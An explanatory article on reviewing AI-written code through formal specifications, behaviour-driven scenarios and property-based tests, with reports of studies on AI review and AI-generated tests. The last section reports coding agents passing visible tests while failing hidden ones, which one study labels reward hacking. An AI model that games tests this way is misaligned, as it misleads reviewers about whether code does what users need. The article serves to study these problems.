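# Formal specifications and behaviour-driven tests as a way to review AI-written code

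## Why does AI-written code need something to be checked against?

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from how the program does it. It is formal if a machine can check code against it. Some formal specifications are logical formulas, and a program called a verifier can try to prove that code satisfies them. Behaviour-driven tests are closer to ordinary English. Each describes a concrete example of wanted behaviour, and a tool runs that example against the program. Engineers used both long before AI could write software. Both have become more relevant because of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code on their own over many steps. These agents can produce code faster than people can read it.

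Software teams usually rely on code review as a safeguard. A programmer bundles changes into a pull request, a colleague reads it and may ask for corrections, and the approved changes are merged into the shared code. This works if the colleague has time to read the changes and knows what they should do. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. The problem with the second is harder to see, but a one-line program is enough to show it.

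### A request with two meanings

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from Microsoft Research, starts from a request that sounds too simple to go wrong: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. Take the list `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`. One person who makes this request wants a single copy of each number and expects `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Another wants every number that occurs more than once to disappear, and expects `[1, 3, 4]`. A language model typically answers with this Python function:

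```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

A Python dictionary holds each key only once and keeps keys in insertion order, so the function returns `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. The code is short and idiomatic and runs without errors, but it is wrong for the second person. A reviewer who has only the code can't find the mistake by reading it, because the code correctly solves a different problem.

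The distance between what a person wants and what the program does is the intent gap. Lahiri closes it here with a postcondition, a statement of what must hold of the result after a function has run. (A precondition, its counterpart, states what must hold of the input beforehand; here, that the input is a list of integers.) Written out as loops, the postcondition for the second reading is:

```
for x in result:
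    assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers:
    if numbers.count(x) == 1:
        assert x in result
```

The first loop requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include every such number. The result `[1, 2, 3, 4]` fails the first loop because 2 occurs twice in the input, and `[1, 3, 4]` passes both.

`[4, 1, 1, 3]` also satisfies the postcondition, which doesn't restrict order or stop the function from returning the same number twice. If the person cares about either, this specification is too weak, because it accepts wrong behaviour. It is just as easy to write a specification that is too strong and rejects right behaviour. Someone who notices the problem with order might add a rule that the result must be ascending, which suits the example. But for the input `[3, 1, 2, 2]`, a person who wants the original order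 kept expects `[3, 1]`, and the new rule rejects it. A faithful specification is neither too weak nor too strong for what the person meant. Lahiri measures the same two properties as completeness (the specification rejects incorrect programs) and soundness (it does not reject valid ones).

These faults lie in the specification, so checking the code will not find them. Verification means checking that code meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification says what people want. The model's function would pass verification because it satisfies the rule "every number in the input appears exactly once in the result" for every possible list. The rule would fail validation by the second person.

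Software testers use the related term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether an output is right for a given input. The expected answer `[1, 3, 4]` is an oracle for one input, and the postcondition is an oracle for all inputs, though it has the holes just described. Lahiri points out that the only oracle for the specification is the user. What the user meant is in the user's head, so a machine can at best compare the specification with other things the user has written or approved.

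Specialists use the word "specification" less consistently than these definitions suggest. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Some participants reserved the word for a description of expected behaviour, while others thought nearly any software artefact, including code, could count. They gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss properties instead, such as whether a specification is formal, readable or easy to modify. They were closer to agreement about the prompts that people type to coding agents, which are becoming a common way to specify software. Participants noted that unstructured prompts are a poor way to specify complex systems that somebody has to debug and maintain.

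### From single examples to proofs

People can put very different amounts of effort into specifying what they want a program to do. Lahiri distinguishes four levels of specification, according to how much of the program's behaviour each covers.

The check that takes the least effort to write is a single example: `remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4])` should return `[1, 3, 4]`. Anyone who can work out the answer by hand can write one, for a program in any language. The scenarios of behaviour-driven development are examples of this kind, written in near-ordinary prose with lines beginning Given, When and Then. An example covers only the input it names, so a function that always returned `[1, 3, 4]` would pass. Still, most of what the person needed was to distinguish the two readings of the request (removing every value that repeats, or keeping one copy of each), and this example does that.

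Assertions that run with the program, like the postcondition above, cover more inputs. Their author has to find a general rule instead of one answer and express it as code, but the rule then applies to every input the program receives, including those nobody anticipated. However, an assertion catches a violation only when one happens, which may be while a customer is using the program, and checking it slows the program down. For a list of 10,000 numbers, the counting in the second loop alone takes 100 million comparisons, while the function being checked passes over the list once. Teams can run such checks during testing and switch them off afterwards, but then the checks cover only the inputs tried in testing.

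A logical contract covers all possible inputs before the program runs. Here, it would state that, for every list and every integer, the integer is in the result if and only if it occurs once in the list. Languages such as Dafny, F\* and Verus let programmers attach such statements to code, and a verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Contracts are harder to write because they need logical quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), recursive definitions, and variables used only in the proof.

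Special-purpose languages are at the far end, where a description is complete enough for a tool to generate the code from it. Lahiri cites 3D, a language for describing binary data formats such as network messages. A tool called EverParse turns a 3D description into a C or Rust parser that is guaranteed to be correct and memory-safe. The user must describe the format completely, and someone must first build the language and its generator, which makes sense only for a kind of task that comes up repeatedly.

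Teams can mix these levels and use one to help check another. For example, running the postcondition on the hand-worked answer `[1, 3, 4]` tests the postcondition before anyone has written the function. Requirements in plain English are not one of these levels, however carefully organised. Lahiri grants that tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, which structures AI coding around written requirements, make it easier to trace code back to its purpose, but a machine cannot check code against prose.

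### What changes when AI writes the code

Programmers misunderstood requests long before AI. Lahiri gives two reasons why the problem is now more serious: the volume of code, and the fact that a language model's code is plausible by construction. It compiles and often passes a few tests, so its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Beyond Lahiri's two reasons, a human programmer who is unsure which duplicates to remove, for example, will probably ask. If a model generates the code without a clarifying question, its training data determines which ones the code removes.

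AI writes a large volume of code at the companies that build the models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but that matters less here because reviewers have to read those lines. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports the company's statement that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

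Elsewhere the share is lower. Developers at more than 500 organisations told DX, a firm that tracks the use of AI in software teams, that AI wrote about 30 percent of the code they merged in early 2026. In a survey of over 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, the figure was 42 percent of committed code. All such percentages are rough. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that the result may depend heavily on what one counts, for instance whether one includes scripts that are run once and thrown away.

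The largest body of evidence on what happens to AI-written code at review comes from a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. They followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 and compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 percent, partly because changes waited longer for a reviewer and partly because the reviews themselves took longer. Comments per change also rose, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had previously argued that most teams approve AI code without real scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading these findings.

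People at these firms still read the code, which takes time. Hiring more reviewers can only help so much, because 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Woodruff adds two reservations that seem worth weighing against the good news: the data come from firms that pay for engineering analytics, which are probably more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages.

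In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to later steps that depend on people, including review.

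Evidence from public GitHub projects is harder to interpret. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. AI alone had reviewed 59 percent of the rest, so about 16 percent of all the agents' pull requests had a human reviewer on record. But in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, the rates of human review were similar, at about 30 percent for agents' pull requests and 31 percent for humans'. The comments people wrote differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix or rerun something, compared with fewer than 2 percent of those on human work.

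Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human authors. But in 40.1 percent of cases, the only person who examined the agent's work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5 percent for comparable self-review of human work. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than human code; otherwise, it gets less. Agarwal and colleagues say that either choice is defensible, and that studies disagree on whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

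Surveys suggest that developers are uneasy about reviewing AI-written code by reading it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In Sonar's survey, 38 percent of developers said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, and only 48 percent said they always verify it before committing. Both surveys had backers with a commercial interest in such results, as a vendor of AI review tools sponsored the first and Sonar sells its own products.

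This doesn't mean that AI code is worse on average. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of 37,623 agent pull requests with human ones, found agent code less likely to contain a security smell, meaning a suspicious pattern such as a password written into the source. Developers reverted pull requests from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, about half as often as those from humans. But a security smell is visible in the code itself, and the remove-duplicates function has none, so a scan for smells would find nothing wrong with it.

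The most popular remedy, AI review, has the same problem. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai. An AI reviewer can find a crash or a security hole without being told what the program is for, but it can't identify `[1, 2, 3, 4]` as wrong without information that the intended result was `[1, 3, 4]`.

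### The proposal

One response is to have people review a specification of what the program must do, rather than the code, and have machines check the code against it. In the running example, a person reads the postcondition and agrees that it describes the wanted result. A machine then rejects the model's function the first time it runs on a list with a repeated number. The agent can rewrite the function many times, and nobody has to read each new version to learn whether it meets the postcondition on the inputs tried. A proof would cover all inputs.

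Lahiri argues that where developers accept AI code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check it against what users intended. The toy example gives some reason for caution. Its postcondition is longer than the function it describes, so it saves the reviewer no reading; a specification helps only where it is easier to judge than the code. The postcondition also failed to reject `[4, 1, 1, 3]`. Someone has to write the postcondition too, and if that is the agent that misread the request, the code and the postcondition may agree while both are wrong, leaving only the person who reads the postcondition to notice the mistake.

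## How does behaviour-driven development turn a requirement into a runnable check?

The postcondition for `remove_duplicates` helps only if the person who made the request can read it, and many people who commission software can't read Python. Scenarios are easier to read, and in behaviour-driven development the people who want a program work them out with the people who build it. The method grew out of test-driven development, a programming practice.

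### From tests to examples

In test-driven development, a programmer writes each test before the code that will pass it. Kent Beck's *Canon TDD* describes five steps: list the cases in which the new behaviour should work; turn one of them into an automated test; change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass; tidy the code if necessary; and repeat until the list is empty. Beck, who calls the method a rediscovery, dates it to between 1994 and October 1995, when he demonstrated it at a conference.

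Writing the list is the step closest to a specification. The programmer asks what should happen if a service times out or a key is missing from the database before thinking about how the code will work. Beck complains that many people overlook this step and believe the method starts with coding.

When Dan North taught the method, programmers were similarly confused about where to start, what to test and what to call their tests. North came to blame the word "test" and replaced it with "behaviour". The idea began with a colleague's small utility that printed test names as sentences, turning `testFailsForDuplicateCustomers` into "fails for duplicate customers". Once programmers named their tests in business terms, analysts and business users could follow the printed list.

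In late 2004, North explained this to a business analyst, Chris Matts, who replied that it was just like analysis. The two devised a template for acceptance criteria, the conditions work must meet before the customer accepts it. Each criterion became a scenario in three parts: Given some context, When an event occurs, Then certain outcomes follow. North's March 2006 article applies the template to a cash machine. Given an account in credit, a valid card and a machine with cash in it, when the customer requests cash, the machine should debit the account, dispense the money and return the card. If the account is overdrawn past its limit, the machine should show a rejection message, dispense no money and still return the card. North also warned that tests which don't describe a system's behaviour comprehensively give programmers a "false sense of security".

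In *Specification by Example*, Adzic (2011) presented examples as a way for business people and developers to specify software together. Reviewing the following decade, Adzic (2020) recalls that many of the teams interviewed for the book valued the conversations that produced the examples more than the resulting tests.

### From a rule to a passing run

Suppose a shop owner tells a programmer that refunds are allowed "within 30 days". *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, from the programmers' association ACCU, divides the work that follows into discovery, formulation and automation.

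Discovery is the conversation. The owner and the programmer talk through some cases and agree that a customer who comes back on day 10 gets a refund and that one who comes back on day 31 does not. In formulation, they turn each case into a scenario. Most tools read scenarios in a format called Gherkin:

```
Scenario: Refund requested on day 10
  Given a customer bought a kettle 10 days ago
  When the customer asks for a refund
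  Then the shop grants the refund

Scenario: Refund requested on day 31
  Given a customer bought a kettle 31 days ago
  When the customer asks for a refund
  Then the shop refuses the refund
```

A computer can't run these lines yet. Automation connects them to the program through step definitions, short pieces of code that each handle one kind of line. Cucumber is the best-known tool for this. In Python, a programmer could use a similar tool called behave:

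```
@given("a customer bought a kettle {days:d} days ago")
def step(context, days):
    context.days = days

@when("the customer asks for a refund")
def step(context):
    context.granted = refund_allowed(context.days)

@then("the shop grants the refund")
def step(context):
    assert context.granted

@then("the shop refuses the refund")
def step(context):
    assert not context.granted
```

The tool reads a scenario line by line. For each line, it finds a step definition whose pattern matches the text, extracts any number from the line, and runs the definition with that number. In the day-10 scenario, the Given line stores the number 10 in `context`, which carries values from one line to the next. The When line calls the shop's program, here a function named `refund_allowed`, and stores the result. The Then line checks the result with `assert`, which raises an error if the expression after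 it is false.

The result of each line has a colour in Cucumber's reference documentation. A line with no matching step definition turns yellow, a line whose definition raises an error turns red, and in both cases the tool skips the rest of the scenario. If the programmer runs the refund scenarios before writing `refund_allowed`, the Given lines turn green, the When lines turn red because the function doesn't exist, and the tool never reaches the Then lines. The programmer now writes the function:

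```
def refund_allowed(days):
    return days < 30
```

Every line turns green. Programmers can rerun the example after each change to the code, and the owner can still read what it covers. For this reason, Cucumber's *Gherkin Reference* describes an example as a specification, documentation and a test.

### What happens on day 30?

Both scenarios also pass if the function has `<=` in place of `<`:

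```
def refund_allowed(days):
    return days <= 30
```

The shop refunds a customer who comes back on day 30 if the code uses `<=`, but not if it uses `<`. The owner's phrase "within 30 days" doesn't settle which is right, because people use it in both senses, and the scenarios don't settle it either. A program passes them if it grants refunds up to any last day from day 10 to day 30, inclusive, and refuses them afterwards, which leaves 21 possible refund policies.

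The programmer asks the owner, who answers that day 30 counts, and they add a scenario:

```
Scenario: Refund requested on day 30
  Given a customer bought a kettle 30 days ago
  When the customer asks for a refund
  Then the shop grants the refund
```

The new scenario needs no new step definitions, because the existing ones match all three of its lines. The function with `<` now fails and the one with `<=` passes. Examples settle a limit when they fall directly on either side of it, and here a refund on day 30 and a refusal on day 31 leave only one possible last day for refunds. If the owner had said that day 30 was too late, 20 policies would still have been possible, and settling the limit would have taken another scenario, for day 29.

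The tool did not flag that day 30 was missing. Someone had to think of it, which is what Beck's list is for. A coding agent given only the original two scenarios could choose either operator and truthfully report that all tests pass.

Even the three scenarios don't cover everything the owner might care about. The step definition passes the function a whole number of days, but a real shop records the times of the purchase and the refund request, and other code has to work out the days between them. If a customer buys a kettle at 11 pm on 1 June and asks for a refund at 1 am on 2 July, the dates are 31 days apart, but only 30 days and two hours have passed. A program that compares dates refuses the refund, while one that counts completed 24-hour periods grants it. The scenarios pass in both cases because they never run the code that calculates the number of days.

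### When a green line means little

So far the step definitions have checked what a reader of the sentences would expect. Nothing in the tool guarantees this. It compares the text of a line with a pattern and has no way to compare the meaning of the line with the code behind it. Suppose that the definition for granted refunds looked like this instead:

```
@then("the shop grants the refund")
def step(context):
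    assert context.granted is not None
```

This confirms only that the function gave an answer, yes or no. A program that refuses every refund now passes all three scenarios. The owner would find nothing wrong on rereading them, because the sentences have not changed.

A programmer can easily make this mistake in good faith. O'Reilly's *Returning Results* explains that Cucumber marks a step as passed unless its definition raises an error, so a programmer who writes `return context.granted` where the `assert` should be has not written a check. Cucumber's reference documentation warns that even returning `false` will not make a step fail. It also warns that people who read only the scenarios won't see setup code in a Before hook, which runs before each scenario. In the shop, such a hook could register every test customer as a member with extra refund rights.

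A less obvious problem is that Cucumber ignores the words Given, When and Then when it looks for a matching step definition. In North's cash-machine example, one Given line puts an account in credit. If someone later ends a scenario with "Then the account is in credit", Cucumber will run the same setup code instead of checking the account, and the step will pass whatever the machine did beforehand.

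In Cucumber's own JavaScript documentation, a sample sentence doesn't match its code. The sentence is about having 42 cucumbers in one's belly, while the code under it compares 42 with the response status of a web request. The example is only there to show the syntax, but a tool that checked meanings would have rejected it.

Beck lists related mistakes in test-driven development, including deleting a test's assertions so that it "pretends to pass" and pasting the program's actual output into the test as the expected answer. Writing the test first offers some protection because the programmer sees it fail before it passes, but it has to fail at the right line. The refund scenarios failed at the When line because the function didn't exist yet, so that run didn't test the Then lines. It would have been better to start with a dummy function that refuses everyone. With the faulty definition in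 place, the day-10 scenario would still have passed, and the programmer would have known that the check was broken.

Someone who reviews scenarios instead of code therefore still depends on the step definitions, which are code. This seems reasonable in the refund example, which has four one-line definitions that would also work for many more scenarios about kettles. A reviewer who can program could read them once and look again only when they change. This saves less work if an agent writes new definitions for every feature, and none for a reviewer who can't read them.

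### Who reads the scenarios?

Behaviour-driven development is reasonably common. *On the Real World Practice of Behaviour Driven Development*, Islam's 2024 doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, cites an industry survey in which 19 percent of respondents used it. The best numbers on whether business people take part come from Adzic's 2020 survey, which drew 514 responses, 339 of them from people who used examples as acceptance criteria. Adzic recruited respondents through his own social media and mailing lists, so they are more enthusiastic about the method than the industry as a whole.

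Among these enthusiasts, 40 percent said that business representatives actively help define the examples. Another 31 percent said that business representatives review examples others have written, mostly together with the team. But 26 percent said that business representatives mostly don't care about the examples, and 4 percent said that they just read the test results. So non-programmers read scenarios, or at least discuss them, in most teams that take the method seriously. The survey doesn't measure how well non-programmers understand the scenarios or how many mistakes they catch.

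Adzic also asked where teams keep the primary source of truth for their requirements, which matters more to anyone who hopes to review specifications instead of code. Even among respondents who run their examples as tests, 52 percent named a task-tracking tool such as Jira, and only 20 percent named text files stored alongside the code, where runnable scenarios are normally kept. Gáspár Nagy, a trainer whom Adzic quotes, knows of teams that paste their scenarios into Jira tickets to have everything in one place. The pasted copy doesn't run, so if an agent edits the original, the business representative may go on approving text that no longer matches the scenario being run.

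The format has also spread further than the method. Of the respondents who used examples, 71 percent wrote them mainly as Given-When-Then, but Seb Rose, who writes books about the method, told Adzic that he sees far more people using the format to automate tests than to work out requirements together. Another finding was that 29 percent of the respondents with examples did not automate them. Those who did were twice as likely to say that their users almost never run into problems (26 percent against 13 percent). Adzic calls this kind of result a correlation, since teams that automate examples probably take quality more seriously in other ways, and the respondents were grading their own products.

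Scenarios and the code behind them also take work to write and maintain, as Islam notes. In the refund example, if the shop extends the period to 60 days, someone has to rewrite the scenarios for days 30 and 31. If the programmers change `refund_allowed` so that it takes two dates, the scenarios can stay but a step definition has to change. And if a new colleague writes "purchased a kettle" where the others wrote "bought a kettle", the line won't match any step definition until someone adds another one that does the same thing.

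Islam studied these problems in open-source projects on GitHub and at an avionics company, where he conducted interviews and took part in the work. He tried behaviour-driven development at the company because it had trouble managing its requirements. The difficulties he lists include writing tests before code, choosing the right level of detail for a scenario, persuading developers and the customer to use the method, and duplicated effort in large systems. Gherkin also can't express that two things happen at the same time, a serious gap for avionics. AI could plausibly take over much of the writing and upkeep, but it can't make the customer interested.

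### Scenarios written by AI

Language models write fluent Gherkin, so researchers have mostly asked whether the content is right. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) gave 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote one specification per provision, usually with several scenarios. Ten students who knew Gherkin each rated 12 specifications, so every specification had two raters.

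Raters put the specification in the top two of five grades for clarity in all 120 assessments, and for completeness in 94 percent. The two models did about equally well. Raters gave the top grade for clarity in 90 percent of assessments, but for completeness in only 75 percent. In the other quarter, they thought something from the law was missing, even if it was minor.

Two of the flawed specifications illustrate such errors. Under one provision, inspectors determine the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20 °C. The model wrote a scenario in which the system displays a warning and refuses to record a measurement at any other temperature. This is too strong because it rejects a system that measures the liquid at its actual temperature and calculates the volume at 20 °C. Another provision requires the words "Imported by" or "Imported for", in English and French, before the name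 of the Canadian company on certain foreign foods. The model's scenarios were too weak because they required the company's name but not the phrase, so a label without the phrase would pass.

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous errors, because unsafe software could pass its tests and fail only in use or in front of a regulator. Omissions are also harder to catch than invented content, which is visible on the page, because the reader has to know the law or compare the scenarios with it clause by clause. The raters could compare the scenarios with the provision, but nobody ran the scenarios or checked them against an expert's version, so the ratings measure how good the specifications looked to careful students.

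In *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models*, Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei (2026) collected 500 user stories (one-sentence requirements of the form "As a content manager, I want ...") from four products of one software company, along with the detailed descriptions and scenarios the company had written for them. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote their own scenarios. Experienced testers graded 200 scenarios from each model on a five-point scale, giving average scores of 4.06 for Claude, 3.79 for GPT-4o and 3.39 for Gemini. However, a different pair of testers graded each model, so some of the difference in scores may come from the graders.

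The study prompted models for a single scenario covering the most important "happy path", the case in which everything goes as the user hopes. For the refund rule, that might be day 10. A high grade therefore means that a model can write a good day-10 scenario, but it is little evidence of whether the model would think of day 30.

For the larger experiments, Rathnayake and colleagues used another model, DeepSeek-R1, as the grader, because its grades had agreed best with the testers'. Its absolute grades look unreliable. With the same type of prompt and settings, it gave GPT-4o's scenarios an average of 3.55 on the sample of 200 stories and 4.63 on all 500. The choice of sample can't explain this gap, because the other 300 stories would have needed an average of 5.35 out of 5. Comparisons within one experiment seem safer, and one shows a large difference. When the models were given the user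 story without the detailed description, their averages fell from 4.17–4.63 to 3.16–3.37. With the description alone, they stayed at 3.99 or above. The user story contains too little to specify the feature, and the models could not supply details the company had decided elsewhere.

Neither study turned its scenarios into tests. *Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (Ferreira, Viegas and colleagues, 2025) did, using two tools built on GPT-4 Turbo at Critical TechWorks, a software company in the car industry. One of them, AutoUAT, writes scenarios from user stories. Staff used it 166 times in two months and answered a feedback question after 65 of those uses, saying in 62 cases that the result was useful. One user reported that the tool had produced an error case the team had not considered, and that the team then designed a new error screen. The model had prompted the sort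 of discovery that Adzic's teams credit to conversation.

The other tool, Test Flow, takes the scenarios and the code of the web pages under test, and writes the code that runs the check. Ferreira and colleagues tried it on 50 scenarios from an online shop and compared each test with its scenario by hand. Every test was valid code, but only 30 accurately reflected the scenario. Twelve of the others were inaccurate because the story and scenario left out context that the model needed, four needed a one-line fix, and four were not worth repairing. Adding the missing context and making the small fixes raised the number of accurate tests to 46. The main reported figure, 92 percent "helpful" tests, includes these repaired tests.

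These numbers are direct evidence that AI can write a check that doesn't match its sentence. A person who approved all 50 scenarios without opening the tests would have been wrong about what 20 of them checked. Mismatched tests that pass are worse than those that fail, because a failure gets attention, while a passing mismatched test looks exactly like one that works.

All six models came out between late 2023 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors, particularly the plain coding mistakes. But missing information caused 12 of Test Flow's 20 mismatches and most likely the drop in grades when models saw only the user story. A stronger model may flag "within 30 days" as ambiguous instead of silently choosing an operator. That would be a real improvement, but the team would still need to get the answer from the shop's owner. Rathnayake and colleagues worry that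 generated scenarios will replace such conversations, and suggest using models for drafts that people then refine.

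## What has been shown when AI-written code passes its tests?

Even if the step definitions match their sentences and each test checks what its author intended, a passing test shows only that the program behaves as wanted for one input. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, calls a bug fix plausible if it passes a given set of tests. To be correct, the fix must also do what people need on all the inputs it is meant to handle.

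How much a pass is worth depends partly on how rare the remaining faults are. Suppose a fault shows up on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random, each independently of the others. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 tests. A service that handles a million requests a day would run into the fault about 100 times a day.

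Careful testers can do much better by choosing their inputs. The refund function with `<` in place of `<=` goes wrong only on day 30. A hundred random tests, each using a day from 1 to 365, will all miss the bug 76 percent of the time, while a single test on day 30 always finds it. But the tester has to know that something changes at day 30. The formula can also be too optimistic if test inputs are distributed differently from those in real use, or if nobody knows the right answer for each test.

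### Getting more out of tests

A property-based test states a general rule and tries it on many generated inputs. Data compression has a natural rule of this kind, which Lorica (2026) gives in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*: if you compress data and then decompress it, you must get back exactly what you started with. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the rule takes three lines:

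```
@given(text())
def test_round_trip(original):
    assert decompress(compress(original)) == original
```

Here `given` has no connection with the Given lines of a scenario. It makes the library generate texts and run the test on each.

A toy compressor might replace each run of a repeated character with the character and the run's length, so that `aaab` becomes `a3b1`. To decompress, the program reads a character and then takes the digits after it as the length. A programmer who tries `aaab` and a few ordinary words will get them all back intact. But `aaa7` becomes `a371`, which decompresses to 371 copies of the letter a. The round trip fails for any text in which a digit follows a different character, and a generator that includes digits will soon produce one. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler failing text to show the programmer.

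Testers don't have to work out expected outputs by hand, which removes much of the labour of testing. But the rule is still a specification, and it is too weak on its own because a `compress` function that returns its input unchanged always passes. Also requiring the output to be shorter than the input would make the specification too strong, since no compressor that preserves all the data can shorten every text. The tests also still cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If the generator produces only letters, p is zero for the toy's fault and no number of tests will find it.

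Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered copy to see whether any fail. Take the correct refund rule, `days <= 30`, with only the two original scenarios, for days 10 and 31. Suppose the tool plants four faults: it changes `<=` to `<`, changes `<=` to `>=`, changes 30 to 31, and makes the function grant every refund. The scenarios catch the last three but miss the first because neither tests day 30, a gap that passing results alone would not have revealed.

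Some survivors are harmless. Changing `<= 30` to `< 31` makes no difference for whole numbers of days, so no test can catch it, and somebody has to recognise that. A more serious limit is that the tool can only alter existing code. If the programmer forgot that some customers return goods by post, there is no code for postal returns to alter.

Tests can also mislead because the program's author has seen them. A function that gave the right answers for days 10, 30 and 31 and refused refunds on every other day would pass all three scenarios. It would fail a test for day 20 that the owner had kept hidden. But Wu and colleagues point out that once an agent has used a test's result to revise its code, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence, although it can still catch later mistakes.

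In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), researchers used an AI agent to improve how a group of computers agrees on shared data. They told the agent that a separate test set existed but kept its details secret. This discouraged solutions that fitted only the visible benchmark, but some questionable optimisations remained, and people still had to review the result.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

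If a model misreads the request to remove duplicates, its tests are likely to share the mistake, and adding more tests based on the same misreading would not reveal it.

A separate test author helps because two people may not make the same mistake. If each has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a request in a particular way, independently of the other, both will make that mistake only one time in a hundred. One author writing both the code and the tests will make it one time in ten. Real pairs of authors fall somewhere in between, because an ambiguous request tends to mislead everyone in the same way. A second model may therefore help less than hoped. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

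Wu and colleagues review an experiment that suggests how often AI-generated tests accept bad code. On 449 real software issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 fixes that passed generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8 percent) failed the benchmark's own tests, which the researchers had withheld. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0 percent) failed. After the models revised their code using the results of the generated tests, the failure rates rose to 25.5 and 35.9 percent. Each model then had 22 more fixes that passed the generated tests, but only 8 more for Claude and 9 more for GPT-4o also passed the withheld tests.

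Both models are old, and current ones probably write better tests. The figures also don't distinguish between tests that share a misreading with the code and tests that cover too little.

In SWT-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, researchers used AI-generated tests to filter AI-written fixes. About 48 percent of the fixes that passed were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter discarded four out of five correct fixes. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, that tests should accept many different correct fixes for the same issue and reject many wrong ones. The best setup in its main comparison produced tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix in 59 percent of tasks. The tests also classified every sampled fix correctly in only 9 percent of tasks. That figure understates how useful the tests are, because one misclassified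 fix fails the whole task and the benchmark leaves out issues that current test generators handle easily. Still, tests that detect the original fault often fail to distinguish correct fixes from wrong ones.

### Tests before code

Test-driven development is a partial remedy. If someone decides on the tests before the agent starts, the tests can't copy a mistake from the code, but they can still be incomplete. In the experiment with 449 issues, the researchers also tried giving the models the benchmark's own tests for an issue while they worked on it. Some of the resulting fixes passed those tests but broke something else in the program.

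Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined this arrangement on a larger scale in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each agent received a written specification and a set of tests it could run any number of times. These tests checked features one by one, and a hidden set checked the same features in combinations that users would need, according to the specification. For example, the visible tests for a database might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test would do both in the same query.

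Nearly all agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none closed the gap, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably narrow it. The gap also grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, meaning that the agent passed every visible test and no hidden one.

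This growth may come partly from the largest programs having few tests for their size. They were about nine times as long as the smaller programs but had almost the same number of visible tests, an average of 54 compared with 53, so they had far fewer tests for each feature or interaction that could go wrong. All the agents had the visible tests, so the comparison can't show whether having them in advance improved the code.

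Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, the usual term for a system that scores well on a measure while missing its purpose. That label seems too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of gaming. An agent that builds two features correctly but fails to connect them may just have made a mistake. Either way, someone who trusts the passing tests would accept faulty code.

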